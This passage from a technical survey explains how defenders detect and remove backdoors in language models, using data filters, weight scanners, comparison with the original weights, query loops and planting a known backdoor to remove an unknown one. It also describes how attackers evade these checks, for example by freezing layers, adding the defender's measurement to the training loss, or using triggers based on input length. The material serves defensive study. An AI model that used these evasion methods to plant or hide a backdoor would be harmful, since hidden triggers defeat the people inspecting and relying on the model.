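2. They split this matrix into independent directions. The strength of each direction is its *singular value*. They take the 16 largest and divide each by their sum, which gives shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆.
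3. They compute the *spectral entropy*, −Σ *p*_*j* log *p*_*j* / log 16.
4. They look for two peaks in the distribution of scores and discard every example above the valley between them. If there are no clear peaks, they discard every example that scores above 0.7.

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength, 0.25 if two share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with one example in ten poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate from between 50% and 99.5% to 0% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

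The filter also discards clean data. Based on the F1 scores that Zhao and colleagues report, only 54% to 58% of the examples it discarded from the WebQA dataset were poisoned. At that rate, in a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, the filter would discard 72 to 87 of the 900 clean ones. This loss did little harm, since accuracy never fell by more than 1.7 percentage points in the main tests. An older filter, GraCeFul, discarded no clean examples from WebQA but missed about one in nine poisoned ones. The attack success rate was still 0%, so catching every poisoned example isn't always necessary.

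Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and also teach the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The length of the answer may be a simpler explanation. The gradient of the final layer is

Σ_*t* (*p*_*t* − *y*_*t*) *h*_*t*ᵀ,

where *t* runs over the tokens of the answer, *p*_*t* is the list of predicted probabilities, *y*_*t* marks the correct token and *h*_*t* is the list of features that enters the layer. Each token adds at most one direction. Answers in these datasets are often only a few words long, and every attack in the main tests added the same long phrase with a link. If length explains the result, the filter could miss a backdoor like Khilar's, which replaces one capital city with another.

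Another defense, a filter called ONION, deletes odd words from the input. In the same tests, a trigger in the style of the Bible still worked 93% to 99% of the time after filtering, because no single word was out of place.

### Scanning a model's weights

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training data to filter. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for this situation. According to The Hacker News, the scanner first makes the model reproduce memorised text, because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It then picks out short pieces of this text that might be triggers, scores each piece on three signals, and returns a ranked list.

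A backdoor can be detected from the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A backdoored model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, which appears as a "double triangle" in a plot of these weights.

The scanner also measures how much a candidate trigger reduces the randomness of the output. Suppose a model normally has 20 equally likely next tokens, which gives an entropy of log 20, or about 3.0. If the trigger makes one of them 99% likely, the entropy falls below 0.1.

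The remaining signal is that partial or approximate versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues found a similar effect after backdooring Llama-3.1-8B with a random string that made it comply with harmful requests. A different invented word that was not used in the poisoning made the model comply with 33% of these requests, compared with 5% without any trigger.

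The scanner needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or target output. Khilar reports that a method matching this description detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, after trying 510 ways of generating text from each model.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models when the target output was insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. According to the paper, an attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate triggers, which would weaken the signal they provide. This seems feasible, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text largely eliminated false activations in Pythia.

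The first step can fail too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test generated text in only one way, so it is weaker than Microsoft's full search. The trigger was also a theme rather than a fixed phrase, so the model had no exact string to memorise.

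Someone who runs the model can also monitor its activations for signs that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUC above 0.99. They required no information about the trigger, but they may not work on other model families or on backdoors designed to evade them.

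### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

A defender who has both the suspect model and the original can examine what fine-tuning changed. Khilar looks for tokens that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly. The method never runs the suspect model, since doing so might be unsafe. It needs the weights of both models and about six clean fine-tuned versions of the original.

For a weight matrix *W*, let Δ*W* be the suspect's weights minus those of a trusted reference model. The method works as follows:

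1. It runs the original model once on every token in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral sentence openings, and records the features *x*_*k* that token *k* brings to each early layer.
2. It measures how strongly the change acts on each token, σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*_*k*‖ over the matrices that read those features.
3. It makes the same measurement on pairs of clean models, which gives each token a normal average μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*), and computes *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).
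4. It takes each token's highest *z* over the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token made of at least three letters.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. For example, a common word might have σ = 12 in the suspect model, but if clean models average 11.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its *z* is only 0.5. A trigger word with σ = 4 would have a *z* of 10 if clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. In one comparison, the method recovered all three triggers with this step and none without it.

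Khilar fixed the main measurements in advance and then tested them on new triggers. In all 14 backdoored versions of SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger. A variant that only detects whether a model has a backdoor flagged none of six clean models and every backdoored model in the same run. But six is a small sample, and a test that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of six about a quarter of the time.

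An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 during the poisoning, the method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers. When the frozen part extended to layer 12 and Khilar then filled it with harmless changes, the method recovered none of 16. Filling the layers with random noise cost the attacker nothing, as the backdoors still worked every time. In another attack, Khilar added the defender's own measurement to the training loss as a penalty:

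total loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖Δ*W* *x*_trigger‖².

The method then failed on both triggers tested, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some layer, so the method would have found it by reporting one candidate per layer. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

The tested models had at most about 500 million parameters, and the method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The method also detects a trace that the trigger left in the weights, not the mechanism that runs the backdoor. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value still left the attack success rate at 0.97.

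Goldwasser and colleagues, cited by Khilar, proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain simple networks that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker constructs the weights directly, so the proof doesn't show that someone who only poisons fine-tuning data could plant an undetectable backdoor.

### Testing with queries alone

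Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, test a model for backdoors by giving it an ordinary prompt and then feeding each answer back as the next input. They expect the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, so that it may eventually contain a trigger. They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to produce openly malicious text when triggered. They then ran the loop for up to ten steps from each of 20 prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe.

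The chains exposed backdoors in five of the six models. Only 19.2% of the 120 chains succeeded, but a tester needs just one success per model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for one of the 120 combinations. The chains produced two false alarms, so 92% of the alerts were correct. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms, found backdoors in the same five models and reduced queries by 60%. Hasan and Hossain chose this limit after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

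This first check takes little effort, but a negative result is only weak evidence against a carefully made backdoor. The tester has to recognise the malicious output, which is easy for the strings in this study and much harder for a subtly wrong answer.

A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can also use BAIT, a 2025 method that Hasan and Hossain describe. BAIT looks for the target output instead of the trigger by trying each token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible target. It then checks whether the model predicts the same continuation with unusual confidence after many unrelated prompts. On 153 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. An attacker can evade it by training the model on harmless answers that contain parts of the target output.

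### An independent comparison

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they made themselves. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with matching clean models, for comparing methods. The target outputs include compliance with harmful requests, negative sentiment and a wrong safety label. The defender has the weights and knows which kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

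Three methods used gradients to search for an input that produced the misbehaviour. None recovered a planted trigger, but they did find general-purpose *jailbreaks*, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simple look-up did much better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Their candidates included the planted trigger, so the result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once they try it, not that they can find it. Searching for a single-token trigger is feasible, since 24,000 candidates and 150 prompts make 3.6 million tests. Two-token triggers are much harder to search for, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

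The four methods compared did not include Microsoft's scanner, so the comparison does not test its detection rate. The comparison does suggest why Microsoft starts from memorised text, which can shorten the list of candidates enough to make a look-up practical. Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert a defender who never finds the trigger.

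### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

A defender who suspects a backdoor may be able to weaken it without finding the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor, with a trigger they know, and then remove it:

1. They fine-tune the suspect model on 200 examples in which their own trigger produces the kind of misbehaviour they suspect, such as compliance with harmful requests.
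2. They fine-tune it again on 200 examples in which the same trigger appears with a proper answer, such as a refusal.

The second step should also weaken the attacker's backdoor if both backdoors use the same internal mechanism. The table gives the attack success rate of the unknown backdoor before and after. The last column gives a usefulness score from 0 to 10, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

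| Model | Random string | Literary style | Grammatical pattern | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% → 1.0% | 92.9% → 7.1% | 77.8% → 2.0% | 5.18 → 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% → 1.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 5.14 → 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% → 0.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0.0% | 4.60 → 4.08 |

Training the Llama model to refuse harmful requests without planting a second backdoor was much less effective, leaving attack success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the same three triggers. The second backdoor therefore helped, although each result comes from a single run on 99 harmful prompts. Mistral's loss of usefulness is large enough to matter to its owner, but it didn't occur when the defender trained the model themselves and mixed the second backdoor into the original fine-tuning data.

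A defender who tries to remove a backdoor by planting and then removing another one has to guess what the attacker's backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and then removed a backdoor that made the model insult the user, a backdoor for harmful requests barely weakened. They did not test backdoors designed to work through a different mechanism.

Bouger and colleagues removed each backdoor by inserting its trigger into 1% of ordinary training texts and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The removal sometimes spread to backdoors with other kinds of output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for French text worked almost every time before they removed the German backdoor and almost never afterwards. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result. Removal changed the Llama model's scores on three standard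 benchmarks by about one point at most.

To explain which backdoors disappear together, they measured how far each removal shifted the activations of every component in the model. For texts that contain the trigger of backdoor *b*, the distance between two removals is

Σ_components |shift from removing *b'* − shift from removing *b*|.

Backdoor *b* usually failed once this distance became small enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93. But defenders can't use the distance to check their work, because computing it requires the trigger, which they don't know.

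Almost all the triggers in this study were three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. When the researchers replaced one backdoor's trigger with a row of emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the one with the emoji trigger. They attribute this to their choice of backdoors and say they could have compared another pair that showed stronger transfer in the original tests.

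### Do these methods work against data leaks?

These experiments tested the defences only on backdoors that change what a model writes, so we can only infer from how the defences work whether they would also catch tampering that leaks training data. The table shows how far they would probably protect against the main privacy attacks.

| Tampering | Trigger scanner | Comparison with the original weights | Differential privacy |
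|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies of a record | No trigger to find | Not possible for a newly trained model | Limits the leak |
| Pretrained model with altered loss on chosen records | Probably misses it | Reveals the change | Limits the leak, but only loosely at a large epsilon |
| Data traps | Probably misses them | Reveals them | Probably prevents clean copies |
| Secret inputs added by training code | Probably misses them | Not possible for a newly trained model | Works only if the owner controls the code |
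| Rule that copies the system prompt | May work if the trigger is a phrase | Reveals the change | Does not apply |
| Rule that repeats fine-tuning data | May work if the trigger is a phrase | Reveals the change | Limits the leak, at a cost in accuracy |

Trigger scanners look for an input that makes the output abnormal, but a pretrained model with an altered starting loss can give normal answers to everyone, because the attacker only needs to compare probabilities after the victim has fine-tuned it. The language models in *Privacy Backdoors* may be a partial exception. The attacker made them memorise the target records, so the first step of Microsoft's scanner might extract some of them. Its later steps would probably reject these records, because a person's address doesn't trigger unusual behaviour, but someone who read the extracted text might wonder why a general-purpose model had memorised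 the address.

The victim's own examples activate data traps, so the attacker does not need to send a trigger. In the image transformer, the loss of accuracy would be a better warning sign than a trigger scan. Chen and Pattabiraman's secret inputs are random noise, and the standard privacy audit also missed them.

Copying rules produce unusual output, so some scanners might find them, but BAIT would have difficulty because the output differs for every hidden text. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input, so Microsoft's scanner would have no phrase to extract and Khilar's method would have no token to return. A chain of queries like Hasan and Hossain's might activate it by accident once an answer grew long enough, and a tester who knew the system prompt would recognise the leak. Krčo and colleagues cite another trigger, made of short strings spread over a whole conversation,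 which a scanner that tests one phrase at a time could also miss.

A defender might also be able to remove copying rules by planting a known one, such as a rule that copies the system prompt, and then training the model to ignore it. Neither removal study tried this. The method has no obvious equivalent for altered losses or data traps, because there is no triggered answer to correct.

A scan also covers only the model in its current state. BadBone becomes active only after the victim adapts the model, so a scan before adaptation can miss it.

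Users can check where a model came from by comparing its checksum with the developer's, without knowing how a backdoor might work. A match rules out a modified copy, whether the change is a trigger, a data trap or an edit to a few neurons like Lazarus, but not a backdoor that was already in the developer's original. If the checksums don't match, a user who only wants the original model can download it from the developer instead of repairing the copy.

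Comparing weights is more useful when the user wants the extra training in a fine-tuned version, but the comparison then shows changes throughout the model, and the user has to decide which are suspicious. An attacker can make this harder by adding real fine-tuning on top of a small malicious edit.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if an attacker poisons the data or alters the starting weights. It should also interfere with data traps, which need one very large update to switch off. In the earlier two-number example, the sum inside the trap has to fall by at least 1 before no input can activate it. If DP-SGD limits the gradient's length to 1 and the step size is 0.1, one example can lower that sum by only about 0.16. The trap therefore stays active, and its weights accumulate a noisy blend of many examples.

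Differential privacy gives a weak guarantee at a large epsilon, as Feng and Tramèr showed with a unit that responds to one chosen record. The guarantee also covers only training data, so it does not stop a backdoor from copying a system prompt, which the model receives after training.
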